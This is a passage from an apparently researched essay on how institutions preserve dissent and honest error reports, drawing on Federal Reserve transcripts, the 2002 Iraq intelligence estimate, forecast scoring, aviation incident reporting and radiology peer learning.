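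The evidence for conformity is weaker than the evidence that the meetings changed. The three-point estimate comes from the topics people discussed, which the software had learned to associate with open disagreement. When Hansen and colleagues used Meade and Stasavage's own record of dissent instead, newcomers again appeared to dissent less, but the difference was not statistically significant. The three-point result was similar in size but no longer significant when the software used 70 topics instead of 40. For the committee as a whole, the estimated chance of agreement with Greenspan did not rise. These later results do not confirm the general decline in dissent that Meade and Stasavage reported, but they may still be right about it, because the two studies measured dissent differently.

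Some of the evidence for preparation is weak too. Hansen and colleagues checked it by testing a false date for the change, October 1990, when nobody expected publication. Newcomers then appeared to quote 3.2 extra figures in the discussion of the economy, not far below the 4.2 after the real change. The false result was too imprecise to distinguish from zero, so it could be chance, but it weakens the case that the real one reflects preparation. Other signs of preparation held up better, as newcomers spent more time on topics about data after the real change but slightly less after the false date.

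### Did the extra preparation make up for it?

Hansen and colleagues measured each member's influence to weigh preparation against conformity. A member who raised a topic scored higher if others talked about it later in the meeting or at the next one. Influence on members who were influential counted for more, much as a search engine ranks a web page by the importance of the pages that link to it.

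After 1993, newcomers' influence on the committee across successive meetings rose by 0.8% to 5.5% relative to veterans, depending on how the researchers compared topics. Their influence on Greenspan rose by 1.6% to 12.4%. Hansen and colleagues concluded that newcomers were contributing more useful information overall, even though they took less part in the debate, and that the benefit of preparation appeared to outweigh the harm from conformity.

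This is reasonable evidence that newcomers did not become irrelevant, but conformity could produce some of the same pattern. A newcomer who correctly guesses what Greenspan will discuss next will look influential, because their topics will match his later ones. The measure also tracks only topics, so a member could look influential by prompting a long discussion of unemployment without ever saying that they thought the chairman's proposal was wrong. In a safety review, one unvoiced objection may matter more than many well-prepared contributions. Hansen and colleagues noted that their findings did not show that interest-rate decisions had improved.

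### Publishing reasons without publishing the debate

Together, the two cases suggest that an institution should publish the decision-maker's reasons and any formal objection, but keep the free debate private. Publication gives people a motive to prepare their written reasons carefully, but in debate it gives them a motive to withhold half-formed thoughts, which they cannot prepare in the same way.

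The Bank of England already separates free debate from published statements. Its interest-rate committee had come to debate freely on the first day of its meeting and read out prepared statements on the second. After a 2014 review by Kevin Warsh, a former Federal Reserve governor, the Bank committed in 2015 to publishing transcripts of the second day after eight years, but not of the first. Hansen and colleagues cited this arrangement as an example of how to keep the benefits of publicity while limiting conformity.

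Warsh now chairs the Federal Reserve and has argued for the same approach there. In a 2023 interview reported in Reuters' *Curbing release of Fed meeting transcripts may improve debate* (2026), he said that officials who know they are being recorded "instinctively tend to hedge their bets". He wanted to record only the final round, in which members explain their votes. In June 2026 he announced task forces to review the Federal Reserve's practices. Their work would cover minutes and transcripts, and he expected recommendations by the end of the year, according to American Banker's *'We have a task force for that'*.

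Donald Kohn, a former vice chair who was on the staff when the Federal Reserve first debated the transcripts, told Reuters that publication had impeded discussion "to some extent". But he said it had also made members prepare more, which matches the research. *Ex-Richmond Fed official calls for greater FOMC transparency* (Koroes, 2026) reports that Robert Hetzel, a former official at the Richmond bank, called for the Federal Reserve to release transcripts and staff forecasts sooner, to make it more accountable.

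The best evidence for separating reasons from debate comes from inside the Federal Reserve's meetings. Under the same publication rule, the same people raised more topics when they could prepare and took less part when they had to react. The Federal Reserve published both discussions, so the research cannot show how members would have behaved if one had been kept private. They might have argued more freely, or prepared less for a debate that nobody outside would read.

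British directions show that senior officials will sign objections they expect the public to read. This is weaker evidence for the distinction because directions differ from transcripts in many other ways. Unlike a new committee member who disagrees with the chair, a permanent secretary is near the top of a career, has a formal duty to object and gains protection by doing so. Junior officials might be just as reluctant to sign a public letter as newcomers were to contradict Greenspan.

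Private debate also makes failures harder to investigate, because without a record an investigator cannot tell who stayed silent. Sarah Binder, a political scientist who has written a history of the Federal Reserve and politics, told Reuters that suspicions would grow once people learned that the Fed was turning off the tape recorder. A decision-maker who writes up the reasons afterwards can also leave out the embarrassing ones, as Woodcock did with Sarepta's finances in the FDA's eteplirsen case. A British direction partly guards against this because the official writes the objection and the minister cannot edit it.

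Publishing every word does not guarantee a full record either, because a committee can easily move its disagreements outside the transcribed meeting. Greenspan used to visit the other governors one by one in the week before a meeting to explain which way he was leaning. Recent chairs have also sounded out colleagues in advance, and Kohn said this takes away spontaneity too. These conversations probably do not explain the research findings, since the results became stronger when Hansen and colleagues left out the governors, the members most likely to have had such conversations.

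The evidence therefore supports publishing reasons and formal objections, but it does not show that a completely unrecorded debate is better. A safety review could ask each reviewer for a short written judgment before the meeting, when there is not yet a majority to join. Reviewers could then argue without a transcript and revise their judgments afterwards, adding a sentence on what changed their minds. The decision record would hold both versions and the decision-maker's signed reasons. This would preserve a doubt that someone dropped under pressure without preserving every clumsy remark. Junior reviewers would still have to sign their disagreements, so they would need protection from whoever reads them.

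## Stating uncertainty in intelligence estimates

In October 2002, American intelligence agencies reported that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. The State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed about the nuclear programme, and its objection appeared in the same document, but nobody had to answer it. The United States and its allies invaded five months later and found neither the weapons nor the programme. The agencies later adopted rules on how analysts should express doubt. Whether analysts follow such rules willingly depends on whether they lose influence by admitting uncertainty and on how their managers judge forecasts that turn out wrong.

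### Where the dissent appeared

A National Intelligence Estimate gives the agencies' joint view of a major question. The one on Iraq was about 90 pages long, and the agencies wrote it in less than three weeks because senators wanted it before voting on whether to authorise war. It opened with a summary, which the White House released in July 2003. The summary, reproduced in *Key Judgments [from October 2002 NIE]* (2002), begins with a judgment that Iraq "has chemical and biological weapons" and, if left unchecked, "probably will have a nuclear weapon during this decade".

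A note in brackets then refers readers to the end of the summary, where the State Department's bureau gave its own view in two paragraphs. The bureau thought Iraq was making at least a limited effort to acquire nuclear capabilities, but saw no compelling evidence of a full weapons programme. The main dispute was about aluminium tubes that Iraq was trying to buy. Most agencies thought they were for centrifuges, which spin at high speed to enrich uranium. The bureau accepted the Energy Department experts' view that the tubes were poorly suited to this, and thought they were probably for artillery rockets. The Energy Department still believed, on other evidence, that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme.

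Another of the bureau's objections was much harder to find. On page 24, the agencies wrote that Iraq was trying to buy uranium, and mentioned reports that it had approached three African countries. The bureau called these claims "highly dubious", but its comment was on page 84, in an annex about the aluminium tubes. Staff had accidentally separated the comment from the claims while rearranging the document.

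The presidential WMD Commission's *Case Study* later reported that investigators in Iraq had found no attempt to rebuild the nuclear programme after 1991 and had concluded that rocket production best explained the tubes. The bureau had therefore been right to doubt the nuclear programme. But a dissent procedure can only bring out doubts that somebody already has, and the summary contains no dissent from the claim that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, which was also wrong. The agencies had "high confidence" in the biological part, which relied largely on one informant, code-named Curveball, who had made up his story.

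### Who read it

In July 2003, reporters asked how the president and his national security adviser could have been unaware of the doubts about African uranium. An unnamed official replied, "They did not read footnotes in a 90-page document" (White House, *Senior Administration Official Holds Background Briefing on Weapons of Mass Destruction*, 2003).

The president probably knew about the argument over the tubes. Waas (2006), in *What Bush Was Told About Iraq* (National Journal), reported that the president received a one-page summary of the estimate in early October 2002 and that officials had told him about the dissents by the State and Energy departments. The commission also found that the President's Summary included the State Department bureau's view that Iraq's nuclear effort was limited at most.

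Few members of Congress read the whole estimate. Jackson's *U.S. Intelligence on WMDs in Iraq* cites congressional aides who said that no more than six senators and a handful of House members had read past the five-page summary. In a 2007 survey, 22 senators said they had read it all, but Jackson suspected that some were too embarrassed to admit they hadn't. Anyone who finished the summary would have seen the main dissent on the nuclear programme, though not the comment about uranium.

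The public saw a less cautious version, a 28-page White Paper that the CIA published on 4 October 2002. *Report Says CIA Distorted Iraq Data* (Priest, 2004) describes the differences a Senate committee later found between the White Paper and the classified estimate. The classified text read "We assess that Baghdad has begun renewed production" of chemical weapons, but the public text left out "We assess that". The official who wrote the White Paper said this was a stylistic choice, because he did not know whether the agencies or the whole government would publish it. The committee noted that a 1998 paper had expressed doubt without using the word "we".

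The White Paper mentioned the dispute about the tubes only by stating that "some" specialists believed the tubes were for conventional weapons. Readers could not tell that these specialists included the government's own nuclear experts. Leaving out names can protect an individual reviewer, but here it hid the dissenters' expertise, which was the best reason to take their dissent seriously.

### Why writing it down was not enough

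Agencies could disagree in the estimate without resolving their disagreement. The White House official explained that the process allowed footnotes, but the document stated what most agencies believed. Counting agencies is a poor way to decide a technical question. The Army's specialists on conventional weapons had sided with the CIA and judged that the tubes were very unlikely to be for rockets. Yet the tubes exactly matched the dimensions of those in a rocket Iraq already made, and the Energy Department had published the details in August 2001. The Army's two main rocket analysts did not know those details.

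In September 2002 a CIA officer suggested finding the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied. The CIA refused because it had already decided that Iraq's aluminum tubes were for centrifuges. At the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a manager has to answer an objection before the commission issues a disputed document. A similar rule might have made the CIA check the rocket's specifications.

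The commission also found that analysts had reversed the burden of proof by asking for evidence that Iraq did not have the weapons. They had badly underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme before the 1991 Gulf War and did not want to be fooled again. Some therefore treated evidence for the rocket explanation as an Iraqi cover story. Asking for proof of safety is often sensible, and NASA's managers had done the opposite when they asked engineers to prove danger. But no evidence could have changed the minds of analysts who counted contrary evidence as deception.

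Later documents also left out the dissent. In January 2003 the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff asked why analysts thought Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The CIA's reply cited the uranium reports but did not mention the State Department bureau's warning that documents about a purchase from Niger might be fake, as they were. The Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures* notes that the CIA also left out the bureau's dissent when it analysed Iraq's weapons declaration in December 2002.

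That January the president told Congress that the British government had learned that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa. When reporters asked about the missing dissent, the White House official said that a president could not disclose every disagreement, such as an adviser's preference for an $18 billion tax cut over a $20 billion one. The comparison is weak because advisers who prefer different tax cuts may agree on all the facts, whereas the bureau doubted that the evidence for the uranium claim was true.

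The Energy Department may have held back part of its dissent. It rejected the main evidence for a nuclear programme but still concluded that the programme existed. Its analyst denied any political pressure, but told the commission that the department "didn't want to come out before the war" and say otherwise. The commission found no evidence that political pressure had influenced the agencies' assessments, but officials can avoid an unwelcome conclusion without anyone telling them to.

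A more prominent dissent might not have changed the vote. Bob Graham, who chaired the Senate intelligence committee, read the full estimate and voted against the war, but Jackson doubts that many others would have done the same. Even the sceptical bureau thought Iraq was making some nuclear effort, and most agencies were confident about the other weapons.

### Separating probability from confidence

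In 2004 Congress required the agencies to check whether their reports expressed uncertainty properly. Intelligence Community Directive 203 put this into practice in 2007. A revised version, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), comes from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the agencies. Analysts who use words for a probability must choose them from a fixed scale:

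| Term | Alternative | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

On this scale, the claim that Iraq would "probably" have a nuclear weapon within the decade would mean a 55% to 80% chance, but readers in 2002 had to guess what "probably" meant.

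Analysts must also distinguish the probability of an event from their confidence in the basis for that judgment. An analyst can be highly confident that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, but have low confidence in a 50% estimate that a foreign factory makes weapons, because one new photograph could change the estimate. The directive bars analysts from putting a probability and a confidence level in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two.

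Other parts of the directive address how the agencies handled dissent and doubt over Iraq. Analysts should point out significant disagreements between agencies and, where appropriate, say what new information would change a judgment. They should not avoid difficult judgments to reduce the risk of being wrong. An analyst who suspects bias or political interference can raise this confidentially with an ombuds, an official who holds no other post in the office. Analysts at other agencies normally have to try their own agency's procedures first, but can skip them if they think the matter won't be kept confidential there.

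These rules would have made it harder to publish the 2002 estimate in the same form, but they apply to intelligence agencies, not to presidents or their speechwriters. The system for confidence levels has also caused years of confusion, according to NIU (2024), a paper that the National Intelligence University wrote around 2019. The 2007 directive did not define the levels, and agencies disagreed about whether to base them only on source quality or also on factors such as the difficulty of the question. Analysts seemed to choose "moderate" by default. The confusion continued after the 2015 rule about separate sentences.

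One difficulty is that probability and confidence are not fully independent. The university's paper gives the example of an analyst who is "almost certain" that one country will invade another tomorrow but has low confidence in that judgment. This combination makes little sense, because weak evidence is a reason not to be almost certain.

The scale would also need changes for safety reviews. It would label a 4% chance that a rocket will explode "almost no chance", although most people would consider that too dangerous to fly. It also has no term for a one-in-1,000 chance and can't distinguish that from one in a million. Safety reviewers would do better to give numbers, at least for small risks. The Defense Intelligence Agency tried percentages in two of its main product lines in 1976, amid general dissatisfaction with the quality of intelligence, according to *ICs Struggle to Express*. It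 later dropped the experiment.

### Does admitting doubt cost influence?

A reviewer who expects to be ignored for saying "20%" has a reason to say "safe" or "unsafe" instead. Gaertig and Simmons (2018), in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, tested whether people prefer certainty. In 11 studies, 4,806 participants received advice about uncertain events, such as the result of a sports match, and made their own forecasts. They then rated the advice or chose between two advisers.

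The studies varied how confident the adviser sounded separately from how certain the advice was. Participants gave lower ratings to advisers who said they were "not sure", but not to those who gave a range, a numerical probability or a statement that one result was more likely than another. Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* mentions one exception: people disliked it when an otherwise confident adviser added "probably".

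In later experiments, Gaertig and Simmons (2023) let people choose between their own forecast and an adviser's. In all but one study, people were more likely to choose the adviser's forecast if it came with a confidence interval, a range that probably contains the true answer, though not all of these differences were statistically significant. A reviewer might therefore do better to say "I put the risk between 10% and 20%" than "I'm not sure, but it might be dangerous".

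*The effects of communicating scientific uncertainty on trust and decision making* (2022), however, found that people trusted public health information less, and relied on it less, when a label described the evidence behind it as low or uncertain in quality than when there was no label. Some of this drop is appropriate, since people should rely less on weak evidence. But labeling evidence as high quality increased trust only a little compared with no label. A communicator with weak evidence therefore has a reason to leave the label off. Directive 203 partly removes that choice by requiring analysts to explain the basis for their uncertainty.

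Rude (2023) lists several studies in which experts seemed more credible when they made overly precise forecasts, and others in which giving a range did not hurt their credibility. Rude suggests that the difference may depend on what kind of uncertainty people perceive. Most people accept that luck affects a football match, so an adviser who gives a 60% chance may still seem knowledgeable. But if an engineer gives a 60% chance that a seal will hold, a manager may think the engineer should have found out. The experiments on sports forecasts may therefore understate the penalty for admitting uncertainty in a safety review, especially since the participants had no power over the adviser's career.

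### Judging people by their forecasts

A reviewer who gives probabilities can build a track record, which might reduce the need to sound confident. In 2014 David Mandel and Alan Barnes compared about 1,500 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports with what later happened. The analysts were good at distinguishing events that would happen from those that would not. Their main fault was underconfidence, meaning their probabilities were too close to 50%. An underconfident analyst might say 75% about events that happen 90% of the time.

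The analysts were more underconfident in forecasts that mattered more to policy. Perhaps they feared that a confident mistake would hurt them more than a cautious forecast, as reputational theories of advice would suggest, but the pattern alone does not show why they were cautious. Safety reviewers with the same habit would exaggerate small risks and understate large ones.

Researchers often measure the accuracy of such forecasts with the Brier score. For each forecast, they take the stated probability *p* and subtract 1 if the event happened or 0 if it did not. They square each result and take the average. A perfect score is 0, and the worst possible score is 1. Suppose three reviewers assess the same four risks, and only the first one on the list goes wrong:

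| Chances given to the four risks | Squared errors | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 60%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 0.16, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 25% each | 0.56, 0.06, 0.06, 0.06 | 0.19 |
| 0% each | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 |

Calibration alone is not enough to make a reviewer useful. The reviewer who gave every risk a 25% chance was perfectly calibrated, because one in four occurred, but those estimates did not help identify which ones would.

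The Brier score, where lower is better, also rewards honesty. A reviewer who believes a risk is 30% can expect a score of 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21 by saying so. Reporting 10% to avoid conflict raises the expected score to 0.25, and reporting zero raises it to 0.30. Exaggerating the risk also makes the expected score worse.

An honest reviewer can easily look bad over a small number of cases. If a perfectly calibrated reviewer gives 20 independent risks a 10% chance each, four or more will still go wrong about 13% of the time. If another reviewer also says 10% for 20 risks but the true chance is 20%, three or fewer will go wrong about 41% of the time. A manager who distrusts anyone with four or more failures would therefore often blame the better reviewer or clear the worse one. With 200 risks and a threshold of 30 or more failures, the manager would blame the better reviewer only about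 2% of the time and clear the worse one about 3% of the time.

The State Department's intelligence bureau was right about Iraq's nuclear programme, but one success cannot show that its analysts were generally better than the CIA's. People tend to judge a forecast by its outcome, so they may give too much credit for a lucky success and too much blame for an unlucky failure.

Rare disasters make scoring even harder. If 1% of products are dangerous, a reviewer who gives each one a 1% chance of being dangerous can expect a Brier score of 0.0099, while one who calls every product completely safe can expect 0.0100. Telling these reviewers apart by their scores would take a very large number of cases, and a company may release only a few products a year.

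Reviewers could also forecast more common events whose outcomes are known sooner, such as whether the next test will find a fault or an outside team will reproduce a result. They would write down a probability before seeing each outcome, and managers would look at their scores only after many forecasts. Skill at predicting tests may not carry over fully to predicting disasters, but it would be fairer evidence of a reviewer's judgment than a single accident or safe launch.

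## Tolerating honest error: aviation reports and radiology peer learning

Even a good reviewer will sometimes approve something that turns out to be unsafe. If an organisation punishes every such miss, reviewers have reason to hide their mistakes, and nobody else can learn from them. In the 1970s, American aviation authorities began protecting people who report their own errors. More recently, many radiology departments have stopped scoring doctors on their mistakes in reading scans. People in both fields now share far more errors, but there is much less evidence that they make fewer. Someone still has to decide which errors are too serious to excuse.

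### Reporting a mistake to NASA

In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early while approaching Washington and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had made the same mistake a few weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots did not receive the warning. *NASA ASRS Reports*, a guide from the American pilots' association AOPA, traces the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) to an investigation of a 1974 crash that revealed how little information people in aviation shared.

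The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started the programme in April 1975. But the FAA fines pilots and suspends their licences, so pilots had a reason not to report their errors to it. That August, the FAA agreed that NASA would receive the reports instead. NASA researches aviation as well as spaceflight and has no power to punish pilots.

Anyone, including pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew, can send NASA a safety report. The form has a strip with the reporter's name and contact details, according to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021). NASA staff can use the strip to contact the reporter with questions, then stamp it with the date and return it without keeping a copy. They also delete anything else that could identify the people involved. The FAA has promised not to ask for the reports or use them to punish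 anyone, and says that nobody's confidentiality has been breached under NASA's management.

The returned strip matters if the FAA learns about the incident in some other way, for instance from a controller. The FAA can still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if all of these conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent, not deliberate.
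- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or reveal a lack of qualification or competence.
- The FAA had not found the pilot in violation of its rules during the previous five years.
- The pilot can prove that they sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of the date when they knew or should have known about it.

The five-year condition excludes people the FAA has caught before, not people who report often. But a pilot who escapes a penalty can still have a violation on record, and would then have no protection if the FAA caught them again within five years. Reports about crimes and accidents are not confidential, and NASA passes them to the authorities with names attached.

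The system therefore makes it safer to admit a mistake and gives people a reason to do it quickly. AOPA says pilots often file to get the waiver. According to its newsletter, NASA's *CALLBACK*, the programme receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has received over 2.3 million in total.

A similar rule for safety reviewers would protect someone who noticed last week's mistake before it hurt anyone, but not someone whose approval had already led to a disaster. This would still be useful, because the same mistake can cause both a near miss and a disaster, as it did in Virginia.

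### What Denmark's figures can prove

In 1997 Denmark's freedom of information law forced the country's aviation regulator to reveal what people had written in incident reports. Airlines complained, and the regulator received half as many reports in 1998 as in 1996, according to *Learning from Incidents* (Christensen, 2007), a presentation by one of the regulator's directors. In 2001 the Danish parliament unanimously changed the law.

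The new law required pilots, controllers, aircraft mechanics and airports to report incidents and made it an offence not to. In return, nobody could prosecute or discipline a person over an incident they had reported within 72 hours. The protection did not cover accidents, sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse. SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024) notes that revealing a reporter's identity also became an offence. An employer could still retrain a controller or take them off duty to keep flights safe, but not as a punishment.

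Global Aviation Information Network's *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), a guide by an industry and government group, contains the best-known result. Danish air traffic controllers filed 980 reports in the first year of non-punitive reporting, compared with 15 the year before. But reports of aircraft coming closer together than the rules allowed rose only about threefold, from 15 to between 40 and 50. The old total apparently consisted entirely of these incidents, while the new one included many other events, such as equipment failures and departures from procedure. Pilots' reports rose by more than 75%, according to ICAO's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), a paper that Denmark presented to the UN's aviation agency.

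Protection from punishment probably does not explain the whole increase. In the threshold model's terms, Denmark made speaking less risky and silence more risky at the same time. The air traffic control company also briefed its controllers, let them report by computer and set up a department of six investigators who told the people who filed reports what they had found. The fall after 1997 is clearer evidence that fear mattered, because the main change then was the loss of confidentiality.

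It is even harder to tell from these counts whether flying became safer. The Danish regulator began a campaign in autumn 2002 against runway incursions, in which an aircraft or vehicle is on a runway when it should not be. Recorded incursions in private aviation rose from 23 in 2002 to 52 in 2003, then fell to nine in 2006. The campaign may have caused the rise by prompting people to report. The later fall is more encouraging because the total number of reports stayed at around 3,700 a year, so pilots had not simply stopped reporting.

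Reports from American charter operators were also hard to interpret in 2025. Reports to a programme run by the Air Charter Safety Foundation fell from 210 in January to 146 in June, while recorded rule violations fell from six to none. In its *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025), the foundation suggested that seasonal effects, safer flying or better training might explain the falls, but acknowledged that people might just be reporting less.

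In a study published in 1996, Amy Edmondson, who studies organisations, compared medication errors in eight units at two hospitals. She expected better-led teams to make fewer errors, but units with more supportive nurse managers and better working relationships had higher rates of detected errors. Edmondson concluded that their staff were more willing to admit and discuss mistakes. Another researcher, who did not know the error rates, visited the units and judged how open they were. These judgments closely matched the rates.

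Eight units are too few to settle the matter, and some of the open teams may actually have made more errors. But a hospital that rewarded the units with the fewest reported errors could easily have been rewarding units where staff were afraid to report them. An organisation that counts its reviewers' admitted mistakes runs the same risk.

### How often radiologists are wrong

Radiologists' work is more like safety review than pilots' work is, because radiologists examine evidence and judge whether something is dangerous. They can miss a tumour, or raise a false alarm by sending a healthy patient for a biopsy. The scan stays on file, so colleagues can check the judgment years later.

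Brady (2016), in *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, cites an average error rate of 3–5% in daily work but about 30% in studies that looked back at old scans. Much of the gap comes from the choice of scans. *Analysis of Perceptual Expertise in Radiology* gives similar figures and explains that the higher one, 33%, was for films that contained an abnormality, while daily work also includes many normal scans. If one scan in ten is abnormal and radiologists miss a third of the abnormalities, they miss an abnormality in about 3% of all scans.

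Even experienced radiologists often disagree with their own earlier readings. In 2010 three specialists at Massachusetts General Hospital reread 60 scans of the abdomen and pelvis without seeing the original reports. They disagreed substantially with their colleagues' readings 26% of the time and with their own 32% of the time. These errors and disagreements are too common to blame on a few bad doctors. According to Brady, 60–80% of radiologists' errors are failures to notice something that is visible in retrospect.

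But an abnormality that looks obvious in retrospect may have been hard to see at the time. Researchers asked radiologists to look at old mammograms of women who were later diagnosed with breast cancer. The radiologists found signs of cancer in 41% of cases when they did not know about the diagnosis and in 75% when they did. An investigator who knows the diagnosis could therefore wrongly conclude that the first radiologist was careless.

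Knowing the result can also distort how people judge a decision when nobody overlooked anything. The psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey demonstrated this outcome bias in 1988. In one of their scenarios, a doctor decides to operate on a man with a heart condition, knowing that 8% of patients die from the operation. Students rated the doctor's thinking as worse if they read that the man had died than if he had survived, although they had the same information about the decision. Students who were asked said that the outcome should not affect their ratings.

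If 100 doctors made that decision for similar patients, about eight would lose a patient and be judged more harshly than the others for the same choice. A safety organisation could reduce this bias by asking someone who does not know the outcome to assess the reviewer's decision record. It could include the record among several others so that the request did not reveal the outcome.

### Scoring colleagues' readings

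The American College of Radiology introduced a scoring system called RADPEER in 2002. *Quality care and safety know no borders* describes the scoring as an addition to work radiologists already did, because they often look at a patient's earlier scan when they read a new one. They scored their colleague's report on the old scan from 1, for agreement with their own view, to 4, for a major disagreement. Departments often chose the cases at random to calculate an error rate for each doctor.

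The *CAR Peer Learning Guide* (Torres, Costa and colleagues, 2022), written for Canadian radiologists, cites a study in which reviewers checked 1,690 randomly chosen cases. They recorded no discrepancy in 97.4% of them, a minor one in 2.6% and a significant or major one in none. If even 1% of the readings had contained a significant error, a thorough review should have found about 17.

Serious errors may have been extremely rare in that department, but colleagues had reasons not to record them. In RSNA's *Peer Learning vs. Peer Review* (2018), Jennifer Broder, a radiologist in Massachusetts, said that people "go through the motions of scoring" without giving honest feedback. Some skipped cases with significant errors because they worried that a bad score would affect a colleague's professional evaluation.

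Other evidence suggests that some radiologists resent peer review or are indifferent to it. Torres and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists were more likely to report a colleague's discrepancy soon after one of their own had been reported. Only 186 of 1,405 radiologists surveyed (13%) said they did peer review for any reason other than a hospital or accreditation requirement. About 20% felt it had changed how they worked.

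The scores also hindered learning from the errors that people did report. Donnelly, Larson and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Suggestions on How to Move From Peer Review to Peer Learning*, recall meetings at their hospitals where doctors argued about which score an error deserved, often instead of discussing why it had happened or how to prevent it.

### Replacing scores with discussion

Many departments have since moved to peer learning, and the American College of Radiology has set minimum requirements for departments that want to use it towards accreditation. Radiologists submit instructive cases they come across, instead of scoring a random sample. A case might come from an old scan, a surgeon's findings or a complaint. The doctor who read the original scan gets private feedback. A coordinator or committee then chooses the most useful cases and presents them to the whole group with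 the names removed.

The group discusses what went wrong without giving the error a score. If a radiologist missed a tumour at the edge of the image, others may learn to check there more carefully. If the doctor who ordered the scan left out an important symptom, the department may need to change its request form. Radiologists also submit "great calls", in which someone spotted a problem that a colleague could easily have missed. *Peer learning in emergency radiology* describes a department where 17% of the cases chosen for discussion were great calls and 46% were errors of perception.

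Two 2018 studies compared the methods. *Implementation of a Peer Learning Program Replacing Score-Based Peer Review* (Sharpe, Huffman and colleagues, 2018) examined one radiology department before and after it switched methods. The other study ran both methods for six months at a hospital that performed over 620,000 examinations a year, according to *Electronic Peer Learning Tool Shown to Outperform Traditional Peer Review* (2018), from ARRS, an American society of radiologists.

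| Measure | Scored review | Peer learning | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists taking part each month | 5.0 | 35.2 | Sharpe and colleagues |
| Cases submitted each month | 3.0 | 36.0 | Sharpe and colleagues |
| Improvement projects | 5 | 61 | Sharpe and colleagues |
| Reviewed reports that received an addendum | 0.27% | 11.2% | ARRS |
| Reviewed reports with a possible learning opportunity | 0.53% | 50% | ARRS |

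The last row makes peer learning look better than it should. The old method counted a case as a learning opportunity only if it received one of the two worst scores, while the new one counted a case if a colleague had sent the original radiologist an alert about what later happened to the patient. The addenda are more persuasive, because a radiologist added something to a report. But people choose which cases to submit to peer learning, often because they have noticed something interesting, so we would expect a higher rate.

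These studies are good evidence that radiologists discuss more mistakes when nobody scores their work, but they do not show that radiologists then miss fewer tumours. There is no such evidence for scored review either. *Transitioning From Peer Review to Peer Learning* (Larson, Broder and colleagues, 2020) reported that in nearly 20 years nobody had shown scored review to have a meaningful effect on performance or to measure performance accurately.

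### The radiologist who keeps missing things

Peer learning may protect a doctor who is persistently bad at reading scans. Colleagues could discuss that doctor's errors every month, with the names removed, and never realise that so many came from one person. The doctor's continuing errors would harm patients.

In 2017, David Larson and five colleagues accepted that radiology departments that didn't score peer reviews couldn't use them to judge competence. They called this "an acceptable tradeoff", according to Health Imaging's *5 reasons radiology should replace ‘gotcha’-style peer review with ‘peer learning’*. They argued that the scores were too biased and unreliable to be much of a loss. Even with better scores, a small sample would have made it hard to tell a poor radiologist from an unlucky one, as it does with forecasters.

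Their argument shows that scoring is a bad way to find poor readers, but a department still needs some way to find them. They suggested that its leaders look at complaints from other doctors, anonymous evaluations by trainees and serious incidents. These sources would probably catch a doctor whose errors were frequent and visible, but could easily miss one whose patients went elsewhere for treatment, because staff at the first hospital might never learn that a diagnosis was wrong.

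A department could assess its radiologists more fairly by giving them all the same set of scans with known diagnoses, including enough abnormal scans to reveal a real difference in skill. Larson and colleagues noted that some companies that read scans remotely had begun testing radiologists this way. Radiologists may concentrate harder during a test than in their daily work, so a good result would not guarantee that they work as well day to day, though a very bad result would be hard to dismiss.

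Donnelly and colleagues insist on separating any check for poor performance from peer learning, because few people will confide in a colleague who is also judging them. A safety organisation could do the same by testing its reviewers on old cases with known outcomes and leaving the mistakes they volunteer out of their appraisals. Denmark's air traffic controllers have slightly weaker protection, because investigators can give management a reporter's name if the report suggests that the person is no longer competent. Any retraining that follows must not be a punishment.

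### Hadiza Bawa-Garba and written reflections

Protection works only if people trust it. Torres and colleagues cite an American survey in which 833 of 1,273 radiologists, or 65%, worried that lawyers could obtain peer review data for a court case. In Britain, a similar fear spread among doctors in 2018 because of a criminal case.

Jack Adcock, a six-year-old boy with Down's syndrome, died of sepsis at Leicester Royal Infirmary in February 2011. Hadiza Bawa-Garba, the trainee paediatrician looking after him, thought he had gastroenteritis and did not recognise how ill he was. She had recently returned from maternity leave and was covering for absent colleagues, and a computer failure had delayed test results. In 2015 a jury convicted her of gross negligence manslaughter, and the judge gave her a suspended prison sentence.

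A medical tribunal suspended her from practice for a year. The General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, thought this was too lenient and persuaded the High Court to strike her off in January 2018. The Court of Appeal restored the suspension in August.

British trainee doctors write reflections on their work, including their mistakes, in an electronic portfolio. After the High Court's decision, many doctors believed that prosecutors had used Bawa-Garba's reflections to convict her, and some urged colleagues to stop writing honestly about errors. The Medical Protection Society, which had supported her at the trial, said her portfolio was not part of the evidence before the jury. It also said the court had made clear that remarks written after the event should carry no weight. The case against her depended on evidence about Jack's treatment, including what staff and medical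 experts said about it.

The doctors were wrong about the trial, but they had some reason to worry. Reflections had no special legal protection, and a court could order a doctor to hand them over. In June 2018, a government review led by Norman Williams, a former president of the Royal College of Surgeons, recommended that regulators lose the power to demand reflective notes, but it did not recommend protecting the notes from the courts. Doctors who wrote candidly could therefore rely on the regulator's promise not to demand their notes, but they had no such assurance from prosecutors.

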